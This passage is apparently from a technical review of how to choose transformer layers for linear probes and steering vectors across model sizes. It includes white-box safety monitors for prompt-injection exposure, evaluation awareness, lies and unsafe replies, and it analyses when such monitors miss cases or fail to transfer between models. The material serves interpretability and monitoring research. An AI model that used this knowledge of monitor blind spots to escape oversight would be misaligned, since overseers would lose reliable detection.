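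The safety studies differ in which data they use to choose a layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its layer by cross-validation on the training data, so the choice could not inflate the scores on its evaluation sets. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* used the same held-out transcripts to choose each model's layer and to score it. The paper acknowledges that these scores describe the strongest signal found and don't test a way of choosing layers. Someone who used its method on a new model should expect slightly lower scores.

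### When there is no best layer to find

A sweep gives almost no information about depth when the probe is nearly perfect at every layer, as Hai and Li's bias probes were on sentences with explicit cues. The best layer then depends on a few items. With 200 items per class, AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.997 differ by 80 of the 40,000 pairs. A single positive item can produce that gap by scoring below 80 more negative items at one layer than at the other. A harder test set might reveal a real peak.

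When AUROC is near 0.5, the curve may be only noise. With 200 items per class, the standard error at that level is 0.029, so the highest of 28 layers could reach about 0.54 without any signal. Researchers should first establish that the probe works, for instance by repeating the whole sweep many times with freshly shuffled labels and checking whether the real maximum exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

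A curve with two peaks causes a different problem, because the best layer can jump from one peak to the other as models grow, even if neither peak moves. At the position where the model has to answer a question about spelling, Acharya and colleagues found an early rise in accuracy at about 10% of the depth, which was similar in models of every size. Accuracy rose again in the second half of the network, and much more in larger models. A study that reported only the maximum could mistake the growth of the later peak for a shift in depth, so Acharya and colleagues analysed the first quarter and the second half of the layers separately.

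### Four ways to summarise a layer curve

Instead of the highest-scoring layer, researchers can report the earliest layer whose score is within a set tolerance of the maximum, such as 0.01. This shows where the plateau begins, and it is usually more stable because it doesn't depend on which layer of the plateau happens to score highest. Researchers should fix the tolerance in advance because it affects the result.

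Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, proposed looking at the gain from one layer to the next:

gain(l) = accuracy(l) − accuracy(l − 1)

They also tried giving the probe both layers at once and subtracting its accuracy on the earlier layer alone, so that information the later layer has lost doesn't hide what it has added. They tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. One task was to find a word's grammatical parent (the word it depends on), and another was to find the parent's parent. On average, accuracy peaked at layers 6.1 and 6.7 respectively, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1 for both tasks. The first three layers contributed 67% and 61% of the total gain.

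The layer where information mostly appears can be far from the layer where it is easiest to read. Gains are useful for studying how a model works, but a poor guide to where to place a probe. They are also noisy, since each is the difference between two uncertain scores, and Kunz and Kuhlmann found that the pattern varied a lot between the seven models. Gains also shrink as models get deeper, as Jin and colleagues' jumps do.

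The fourth summary is the loss at a fixed depth, which is the best layer's score minus the score at a depth chosen in advance. Sadeghi and Becker's results for one concept show how the four summaries can disagree. Their probes predicted whether a model would fail to give a correct answer to a trivia question in six attempts. They tested 4,000 questions at ten depths from 0.125 to 0.875. The table shows each summary, calculated from the published AUROCs, with depths as published.

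| Model | Maximum | Earliest within 0.01 | Largest gain between tested depths | Loss at depth 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.009 |

AUROC reaches its plateau at the same tested depth in all three models. The Llama model's best layer is far from those of the other two, and three eighths of the network later than Gemma's. But its AUROC rises by only 0.010 from the start of the plateau to that layer, so the late peak has little practical meaning.

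The loss measures how much worse a probe will be if someone skips the sweep, which is what they need to know when placing it. The Llama model's best depth is twice as far from 0.625 as Gemma's, but its loss from probing at 0.625 is less than a quarter of Gemma's. Distance from the best layer would have made the fixed depth look like a worse choice for Llama than for Gemma.

A small loss can still matter when a probe is already good. Gemma's loss of 0.009 raises its probe error from 0.063 to 0.072, an increase of about one seventh, so studies should give the error at both layers. The measured loss also tends to be slightly too high, because selection optimism inflates the best layer's score but not the score at a depth fixed in advance. This makes it a cautious basis for deciding whether to trust a fixed depth.

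Other results suggest that missing the best layer loses little accuracy when nearby layers score about the same. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) swept every layer of a model to place a probe that grades answers. The selected layer scored 0.833 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, no improvement on the paper's other probes, which scored 0.834 or 0.835.

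### What a study of depth and size should report

Few of the studies that compare best depths across model sizes report enough to tell a real shift from a flat curve. A reader would need:

- the full curve for each model as numbers, with the tested layers and the way of counting them
- the number of positive and negative test items, and of independent groups such as questions or templates
- a range for the best layer, from a paired bootstrap or a similar method
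- the best layer's score on data that did not select it
- the loss at one or two depths fixed in advance, for every model, including the worst case
- the same results on a second test set

The trend between best depth and model size also needs a confidence interval. If all the models receive the same items with the same labels, researchers can use each bootstrap sample of items for every model. They can then find each model's best layer in that sample, calculate the correlation or slope between best depth and model size, and see how much it varies across samples. This shows how far noise in the test items could create a trend, though it can't make up for having only six or seven models.

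In Wu and Wei's truth sweep, the best layer in Qwen2.5-72B was 64 of 80, while the rule of probing at 0.7 of the depth would give layer 56. They compare the best layer with the last one, but report neither a range for the best layer nor how much lower the AUROC is at layer 56. Their standard test set has 36,000 statements, and if the sweep used it, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.94 would be only about 0.001. But the statements come from a limited number of relations, so a test set with other relations could shift the scores by much more. If the AUROC at layer 56 is only 0.001 lower, the 72B model fits the rule as well as the smaller ones do. If it is 0.01 lower, the model is a real exception, and a larger one than the eight-layer gap alone would suggest.

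## Is the layer that reads a concept best also the layer that drives behaviour?

Researchers often say that a model "represents a concept at layer l", which can mean any of three things:

- **Readable:** a linear probe can detect the concept at layer l. A layer sweep tests this.
- **Computed:** the concept first appears at layer l. Testing this requires comparing layer l with earlier layers.
- **Used:** the model relies on the concept at layer l to produce its output. To test this, researchers change the activations at that layer and see whether the output changes. They can add a vector (steering) or swap in an activation from a run on another text (activation patching).

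A toy model shows how the layer that reads a concept best can differ from the layer that drives behaviour. Suppose a six-layer model classifies statements as true or false and stores the result in one number of the residual stream. After layer 1, this number is u, an unrelated quantity equally likely to be −1.5, 0 or 1.5. Layer 2 computes whether the statement is true and adds t, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Layer 4 sets the model's answer to "true" if the number is positive and "false" otherwise. Layer 5 copies u from an earlier token and subtracts it. A researcher probes this number after each layer, then tries steering by adding 3 to it.

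| Layer | Number | Probe AUROC | Answer after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0.50 | Always "true" |
| 2 | t + u | 0.89 | Always "true" |
| 3 | t + u | 0.89 | Always "true" |
| 4 | t + u | 0.89 | Unchanged |
| 5 | t | 1.00 | Unchanged |
| 6 | t | 1.00 | Unchanged |

Layer 2 computes truth and layer 4 uses it, but probes work best at layers 5 and 6. Steering at layers 5 and 6 has no effect because the answer is already set. Steering at layer 1 works, even before the model has computed truth, because the added 3 is still there when layer 4 checks the number. Successful steering therefore shows that a later layer uses the direction, but not that the concept was already present at the steered layer.

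Patching has a similar limit. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) patched activations one at a time between a true and a false statement that named different cities, Toronto and Chicago. In Llama 2 13B, three groups of activations affected the model's verdict, but only the middle group is a candidate for encoding whether the statement is true. The first probably encodes only which city the statement names, and the last already encodes the answer "true" or "false".

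Knowing where a model carries information may not help researchers choose where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not indicate which layer's weights to edit to change a fact. An edit at one layer can override information stored at another.

### Probing and steering at ten depths

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested both probing and steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The concepts were truthfulness, sentiment in Yelp reviews, and whether the model would fail a trivia question. Before the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at about 0.44 of the depth in each model. This was a good choice for probing. AUROC varies little from three eighths of the depth upwards, and the chosen layer's AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept.

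They compared directions as well as layers, using the family

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, w points along the difference between the means, and when λ is small, w gives little weight to directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. Giving these directions little weight helps a probe, but later layers may still use them.

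In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.596 at the chosen layer, yet steering along it changed the model's preferences between answers. So if steering with a probe's weights fails, the layer may still be right and the direction wrong.

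The steering sweep added a vector along the mean difference, scaled to a tenth of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen and a hundredth in Gemma. The truthfulness effect is the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. The tables show this effect beside the AUROC of the best probe direction at eight of the ten depths.

| Depth | Llama AUROC | Llama steering | Qwen AUROC | Qwen steering | Gemma AUROC | Gemma steering |
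|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.874 | 0.063 | 0.821 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.916 | 0.196 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| 0.3125 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.932 | 0.269 | 0.927 | 0.246 |
| 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.938 | 0.308 | 0.947 | 0.368 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.961 | 0.600 | 0.968 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.966 | 0.562 | 0.971 | 0.381 |
| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.961 | 0.121 | 0.959 | 0.047 |
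| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.945 | 0.136 | 0.949 | 0.033 |

In all three models, the best steering depth is one or two tested depths earlier than the best probing depth. In Llama, the probe's AUROC is almost the same at depths 0.3125 and 0.625, but steering is seven times weaker at 0.625.

For sentiment, each prompt is the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect is the change in the log-odds of a positive next word, such as "great", relative to a negative one.

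| Depth | Llama AUROC | Llama steering | Qwen AUROC | Qwen steering | Gemma AUROC | Gemma steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.915 | 0.071 | 0.880 | 0.040 | 0.831 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.957 | 0.228 | 0.920 | 0.229 | 0.922 | 0.086 |
| 0.3125 | 0.971 | 0.300 | 0.943 | 0.364 | 0.957 | 0.253 |
| 0.375 | 0.979 | 0.457 | 0.960 | 0.460 | 0.975 | 0.515 |
| 0.4375 | 0.980 | 0.849 | 0.964 | 0.589 | 0.978 | 0.732 |
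| 0.5 | 0.977 | 1.109 | 0.967 | 0.668 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| 0.625 | 0.970 | 1.097 | 0.964 | 1.041 | 0.972 | 0.772 |
| 0.875 | 0.964 | 1.135 | 0.955 | 1.359 | 0.967 | 0.564 |

Here steering stays strong in the upper layers, and in Llama and Qwen it is strongest at the last depth tested. The probing curves for the two concepts look much alike, so one could not predict from them that the steering curves differ.

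The steering vector is the same fraction of the activation's length at every depth, but its side effects vary. For truthfulness in Llama, steering disturbed predictions on unrelated text about 15 times as much at the deepest layer as at the shallowest. Holding this disturbance constant would make steering for truthfulness at late layers look even weaker. If side effects grow in the same way for sentiment, they may explain part of the rise in sentiment steering at late layers.

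### Why some concepts steer late

The two tests also differ in how directly the vector can affect the score. The sentiment test scores only the next word, which a vector added near the end can change without relying on later layers. Billa (2026) studied this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, using prompts with one-word answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, steering towards a chosen answer worked best at layers 22 to 24 (counting from 0) and had almost no effect at the middle layer.

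Billa's explanation is that adding a vector changes the output by roughly the score the target word gets when the vector is multiplied by the output matrix. The logit lens tests for this alignment between the vector and the target word. In four of five tasks, steering at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate produced at least 99.7% of the largest steering effect.

Choosing the layer by a trained probe's accuracy worked much worse. On the sequence task, steering at the layer with the highest probe accuracy raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Billa reports that probe accuracy was above 93% at every layer, but this is weak evidence that the answer was readable at all of them. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the steering target, "November", as their answer. If the probe's task was to separate those prompts from the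 rest, it could be right about 98% of the time by never predicting "November".

In the same paper, steering against refusal in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B worked from about the middle onwards, so late layers are not best for every behaviour. Steering worked better at the layers where the refusal direction better separated harmful from harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

### Is there a universal steering band?

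Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that the best depth for steering varies less across models than the best depth for probing. They studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images, and measured depth from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Model | Layers | Best probing depth | Best steering depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
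| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The best depths for reading and for steering clearly differ, but the evidence for a steering band shared by all models is weak. Three depths picked at random would fall within a range as narrow as 0.48 to 0.74 about one time in six. In MiniCPM, even steering towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect, so that model's steering peak may be noise.

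Wang and colleagues also report that steering Qwen towards joy at four middle layers was 26 times as strong as steering at the single best probing layer. Steering at a single middle layer was about seven times as strong, and its 95% interval just included zero.

### Steering in two or more sizes of one family

The table collects the layer sweeps that cover several sizes of one model family. It begins with *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and scored each on 50 multiple-choice questions. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the 70B model but tested only refusal. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) averaged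 over personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours in Llama 3.

None of the three studies reports a best probing layer, so the last column uses probing results from other studies on similar models. Layer numbers are as published.

| Model | Layers | Best steering layer | Study | Best probing layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 13 (0.41) | Panickssery and colleagues | – |
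| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Usually 14 or 15 (0.35 to 0.38) | Panickssery and colleagues | – |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | About 0.4 of the depth | Ali and colleagues | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 (0.47) | Hao and colleagues | 14 for truthfulness (Llama 3.1) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 29 (0.36) | Hao and colleagues | 18 to 36 for lies (Llama 3.3) |

From Llama 2 7B to 13B, keeping the same layer index predicts layer 13, keeping the same relative depth predicts 16, and keeping the same distance from the end predicts 21. The best layer in the 13B model was usually 14 or 15. From Llama 3 8B to 70B, the same three rules predict layers 15, about 38 and 63, and the best layer in the 70B model was 29. Both results fall between the same index and the same relative depth. Counting from the end worked about as well as relative depth for truth probes in Qwen2.5, but here it predicts layers that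 are much too late.

In both pairs, therefore, the best relative depth for steering was shallower in the larger model, whereas the best depth for Wu and Wei's truth probe was greatest in their largest model. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and Ali and colleagues found that the best relative depth was roughly the same in all three model sizes. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) offers some support for using the same layer number in larger models. It patched in activations that encode a task, such as translation, and accuracy peaked at a similar layer in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, although the three models differ in depth.

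Ali and colleagues also report that steering gets weaker as models grow, and fit its peak effect with

effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42 × size in billions of parameters)

This gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all the decline occurs between the two smaller models. The curve has three free parameters and was fitted to only three models, so the fit can't confirm its shape. Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B reached the same peak effect as the 8B model but needed stronger steering. A fixed steering strength can therefore make a larger model look harder to steer than it is.

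*AxBench* (2025) comes closest to directly comparing reading and steering in two model sizes, although it tested only two layers in each. It used the mean difference to detect and steer 500 concepts in Gemma 2. Its steering score, from 0 to 2, combines the concept's presence with fluency and relevance to the instruction.

| Model | Layer | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 26 | 0.948 | 0.297 |
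| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 0.946 | 0.178 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 0.955 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 of 42 | 0.921 | 0.158 |

In both the 2B and 9B models, steering was 40 to 51% weaker at the later layer, while detection barely changed in the 2B model and fell somewhat in the 9B. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also found that individual features in these models are harder to steer near the output. Steering failed at 92% of the depth in the 2B model, and at 86% of the depth in the 9B model, most features needed stronger steering than any tested.

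The best relative depth for steering can differ more between model families than between model sizes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found the best steering layers at relative depths of about 0.35 to 0.52 in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 0.63 to 0.70 in a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model. In the Qwen2.5 model, these were layers 17 to 19, close to the best layers for Wu and Wei's truth probe in the two 28-layer Qwen2.5 models (18 and 19). Reading and steering can therefore work best in the same region, even when the concepts differ.

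### Detecting, locating and changing an attribute

Someone who wants to detect an attribute can choose the layer from probe scores on held-out data and ignore steering results. For example, a truthfulness probe at seven eighths of Llama's depth has an AUROC of 0.937, so it can be used for monitoring even though steering at that depth hardly works. But a good probe score doesn't guarantee that what the probe detects affects the model's behaviour.

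Finding where a model computes or uses an attribute requires experiments at each token position as well as each layer. In a model that handles images and text, *Line of Sight* (2025) set the activations of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This was catastrophic in early layers, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's text. By then the model had apparently moved what it needed to other tokens, which fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half of a network has little effect on later tokens. A probe on the image tokens after layer 12 might still work well, but it would be reading information that the model hardly uses from those positions.

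Finding the best layer for changing an attribute requires a sweep that tests steering at different layers, though probe-like scores can shorten it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by how well the two classes separate and steered only at the top three, which took 15 runs instead of 110. With vectors averaged over tokens, this recovered a median of 100% of the best layer's improvement. With vectors from the last token, the median was 90%, and in Qwen the top three layers were far from the best one for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy.

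Whether the best layer for probing is also the best layer for steering depends on the model and attribute. In tests on speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that for speaker age in HuBERT, probing peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, but for gender in Whisper, probing peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23.

If steering fails at the chosen layer, it may help to steer at several layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a probe's weights at a single layer where its probes worked well, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Probes on later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers instead made the effect last to the output.

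## What can go wrong when a layer choice is carried to a larger model?

The most basic mistake is to reuse the layer number. The best layer for probing truth was 18 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 64 in the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B. Layer 18 is only about 22% of the way up the larger model. A script that stores the layer as a number will probe it there without raising an error, because the larger model also has a layer 18.

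Relative depth avoids this mistake, but it fails when the best depth for an attribute differs between models. Manek's probe for evaluation awareness did best at a relative depth of 0.97 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.03 in the 32B model. Using the 3B model's relative depth in the 32B model would put the probe at layer 62 of 64, but the highest AUROC was at layer 2. Moving the probe to layer 2 might not help either, because the early peak probably comes only from the words in the prompts.

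A rule can also fit every model tested so far and fail on the next one. The six smaller Qwen2.5 models have 24 to 64 layers, and a straight line through their best layers for truth gives

l = 0.71 × L − 0.9

The predicted layer is within 2.5 layers of the best layer in all six smaller models. For the 80-layer model, the prediction is layer 56, which is eight layers too early, and no one could have foreseen that error from the fit to the smaller models.

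Larger models often differ in design as well as size. Many are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many feedforward networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. Wu and Wei tested their single-layer truth probe on several such models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. Its probe error was 0.044, between the 0.028 they would expect from an ordinary Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters and the 0.089 from one with 3 billion. They compared all the layers only in Qwen2.5, so these results don't show whether the best depth also changes in mixture-of-experts models.

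Some models also use hybrid attention, which replaces ordinary attention in most layers with a mechanism that takes less compute. If only every fourth layer has ordinary attention, much of the information from earlier tokens might reach the last token at those layers, and rounding a relative depth to a whole layer could put the probe just before one of them instead of just after it. Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B combines hybrid attention with experts, and its probe error was 0.092. That error could be due to the design, the training data or the depths that Wu and Wei tested, and we can't tell which from the error alone.

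### Why nobody may notice

Logistic regression can fit a probe at any layer, and the probe will score every text even if the layer is a poor choice. In Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.82 an eighth of the way up the model and 0.97 at the midpoint. Someone who tried only the earlier layer would have a probe that works moderately well and no reason to suspect that another layer would work much better.

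People may also see a score near chance and conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept at all. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed a fixed middle layer of each Pythia model for a pairing given in the prompt. At the end of training, accuracy was 0.65 to 0.71 in the models with at least 1 billion parameters, but at or barely above the guessing rate in the 160-million and 410-million ones. The small models may not keep track of the pairing, or they may represent it most clearly at another layer, and results from a single layer can't distinguish between these explanations.

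Too few labels can produce the same symptom. Wu and Wei found that a single-layer truth probe needs about 1,800 labelled statements on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 15 on the 72B model, to get halfway from chance to the lowest error it can reach. With a few hundred labels, a probe on the small model would therefore look weak even at its best layer.

### Probe quality is easier to predict than the best layer

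Wu and Wei wanted to forecast how well a probe would work on a new model before anyone trained it. They found that, with enough labels, probe error falls as a power law in model size:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at 1 billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. For truth in Qwen2.5, with a million labels, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The 72B model has 72.7 billion parameters, for which the formula gives

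0.15 × 72.7^(−0.22) = 0.058

The measured error was 0.056. All seven models are within 0.012 of the curve.

These constants come from CC++, Wu and Wei's probe that combines all layers and scores every token. Their single-layer probe follows the same kind of law, with a steeper α of 0.28. The constants also differ between model families, so the law needs refitting for each one. For CC++, doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3.

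To test the law, they fitted it to the three or more smallest models in a family and used it to predict the error of the next size up. They made 72 predictions, covering six attributes, two types of probe and three model families. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

A margin of 0.02 is generous when the error itself is only 0.06, and models of neighbouring sizes often have similar errors anyway. Wu and Wei therefore also counted how often a prediction was within 25% of the measured error. The law's predictions were that close in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last. The law's advantage was larger over longer jumps in model size. When it was fitted to Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, its predictions for the 32B and 72B models were within 0.02 of the measured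 error in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

The law fitted to the six smaller Qwen2.5 models predicted the 72B model's AUROC to within 0.02 in 10 of 12 cases. The line fitted to the same six models' best layers for truth missed the 72B model's best layer by eight layers. Errors in AUROC and in layers are hard to compare, but the best layer is probably harder to predict, partly because noise can move it a long way when many neighboring layers have nearly the same AUROC.

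Width can also improve a probe without moving its best layer. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different parameter counts. On all six attributes, the single-layer probe had lower error on the larger model of each pair, by about 40% on average. One pair was Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, whose best layers for truth are only one apart.

The single-layer law doesn't justify keeping a small model's layer in a larger one, because Wu and Wei chose the layer again for every model and random seed, from five fixed depths (eight for Gemma 4). In all seven Qwen2.5 models, one of the five depths is within 0.05 of the best depth for truth, so the law describes probes close to their best layer. It doesn't apply to a probe left at layer 18 of the 72B model. This problem doesn't arise with CC++, which has no layer to choose.

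Testing the same number of layers in every model of a family also kept the comparison between sizes fair. Before settling on twelve layers per model, Acharya and colleagues took the best of every fourth layer, so they had more layers to choose from in deeper models.

Comparing a new probe's error with the law's prediction would reveal only a badly misplaced layer. In Qwen2.5-72B, moving the truth probe from the best layer to the last one raises its error by 0.018, which is within the law's usual margin.

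### Moving a probe without choosing a layer

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether a probe from one model can work on another without retraining. Copying the probe's weights doesn't work, even between models with the same dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe for one runs on the other. But on multiple-choice questions, probes copied to the same layer of the other model had an average AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. Positions in the activation vector take on different meanings when each model is trained, so the 500th number in one model has no particular connection to the 500th in the other.

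Bakker and Louizos instead describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. The method has four steps:

1. Pick 300 or 600 anchor texts and run both models on them.
2. For each new text, calculate the angle between its activation vector and each anchor's vector in the same model.
3. Train a probe on these lists of angles from the source model.
4. Apply the probe, unchanged, to the lists of angles from the target model.

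The angle between vectors u and v is

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

Suppose a text has the vector (1, 0) in one model, and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. In a wider model, the same text has the vector (0, 0, 2) and the anchors have (0, 3, 3) and (0, 5, 0). The angles are the same, so a probe that takes angles as input gives the text the same score in both models.

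The simplest version uses one layer from each model, at the same relative depth, so it still requires choosing that depth. Bakker and Louizos prefer a global version that joins the vectors from all layers into one before calculating the angles. This removes the choice of layer, but it doesn't weight all layers equally because they don't rescale the layers first. A layer whose vectors are three times as long as another's can contribute nine times as much to u · v.

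They compared the global version with single layers at a fixed depth of 0.8, and with single layers whose depth they chose using the source models. To choose the depth, they tested each combination of source model and depth on labelled data from the other source models and kept the best one, using no labels from the target model. The table gives the AUROC on the target models. The safety tasks are to detect unsafe replies to two sets of prompts, and the maths task is to predict, partway through a solution, whether the final answer will be correct.

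| Task | Fixed depth of 0.8 | Depth chosen on source models | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.851 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.836 |
| Maths, after 64 tokens | – | 0.783 | 0.749 |
| Maths, after 128 tokens | – | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| Maths, after 256 tokens | – | 0.784 | 0.767 |

Choosing the depth on the source models worked slightly better than using the fixed depth in both safety tasks. The gain on BeaverTails is very uncertain because only 2 to 12% of the models' replies were unsafe, so a test set of 200 replies would contain between 4 and 24 unsafe ones. Bakker and Louizos recommend the global version as the more reliable default, but the single layer did better at all three points on the maths task.

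They also found the depth that worked best on the target model's test data. On the safety tasks, this depth often gave a higher AUROC than the one chosen on the source models, though they show the difference only in charts. The source models were therefore not a reliable guide to the target's best depth. Some of the difference in AUROC must be selection optimism, because the best depth was chosen on the same test data used to score it.

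In their most striking result across model sizes, a probe from Llama 1B, using angles over all layers, identified which of two answers to a question was correct from Llama 70B's activations with an AUROC of 0.948. The 70B model's own probe reached 0.960, while the 1B model's probe reached only 0.682 on the 1B model itself.

A likely explanation is that the transferred probe detects which answer the model is about to give, and the 70B model usually gives the correct one. Across the 36 combinations of target model and dataset in the main experiments, probes transferred better to models that answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.976. If this explanation is right, the Llama result is only weak evidence that a probe can be moved to a larger model when the attribute it detects doesn't show in the model's next word.

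Transfer can also fail when the target model does encode the information. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred maths probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. Someone who tested only the transferred probe might have concluded that the model has no internal sign of whether its solution will be correct. The model's mixture-of-experts design can't be the whole explanation, because probes for the multiple-choice questions transferred to it well.

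Bakker and Louizos tried to predict such failures without labels from the target model. On the safety tasks, they measured how similar the distances between anchors were in two models, but this similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.146 with the AUROC after transfer.

### How much does a wrong layer cost?

When someone retrains the probe on the new model, the loss from choosing a wrong layer depends on how quickly the score falls on either side of the best one. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results give a rough estimate of this loss. The table shows how much lower a probe's AUROC is at each depth than at the best of the eight depths given earlier.

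| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.150 |
| 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.077 |
| 0.375 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 0.875 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

Probing too early reduces performance more than probing too late. Reusing layer 18 in an 80-layer model would put the probe at 22% of the depth, where interpolation gives a loss of 0.04 to 0.09. That makes the probe error two to four times as large as at the best depth. Missing the best layer by a tenth of the depth gives a loss of about 0.01 to 0.02 if the probe is too early, and 0.004 to 0.01 if it is too late.

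In Qwen2.5-72B, the 0.7 rule misses the best layer for truth by eight layers, a tenth of the model's depth. If that model's curve has a similar shape to those of the three models in the table, using the rule would lower AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. The error at the best layer is about 0.06, so it would rise by a sixth to a third. This estimate is rough because the three models have at most 48 layers and their truthfulness probes peak earlier than Wu and Wei's.

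The loss is small when the probe is already in a range of layers that perform about equally well. Bakker and Louizos compared ordinary probes at a depth of 0.8 with probes on all layers, training and testing each on the same model. On BeaverTails, the AUROC was 0.965 at the fixed depth and 0.961 with all layers. On Toxic-chat, the scores were 0.886 and 0.892. The fixed-depth results may be a little too high, because they justify choosing 0.8 with charts of test scores.

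For other combinations of model and attribute, an arbitrary layer can be much worse, as it was for the prompt-injection probes on Qwen3.5-9B. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes on angles to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, using six layers between 4 and 24. In Qwen2.5-3B, single-layer probes averaged an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.993 for all six layers together. In the 7B model, the figures were 0.975 and 0.995.

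A small loss in AUROC can matter more in a monitoring system that must raise few false alarms. Suppose the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions with equal spread. The share of positive examples that the probe catches at a given false-positive rate is then

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches 56% of positive examples, and one with 0.94 catches 45%. A layer that costs 0.02 in AUROC would therefore let the monitor miss another 11 of every 100 positive cases.

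## How should the layer be chosen for a new model?

The surest way to avoid a layer where the probe performs poorly is to test probes at every layer of the new model itself. The model only has to run over the labelled texts once, because that run produces the activations of every layer.

### A layer sweep, step by step

1. Decide what the probe will read in use, meaning the kind of text, the prompt format and the readout. Label examples in exactly that form.
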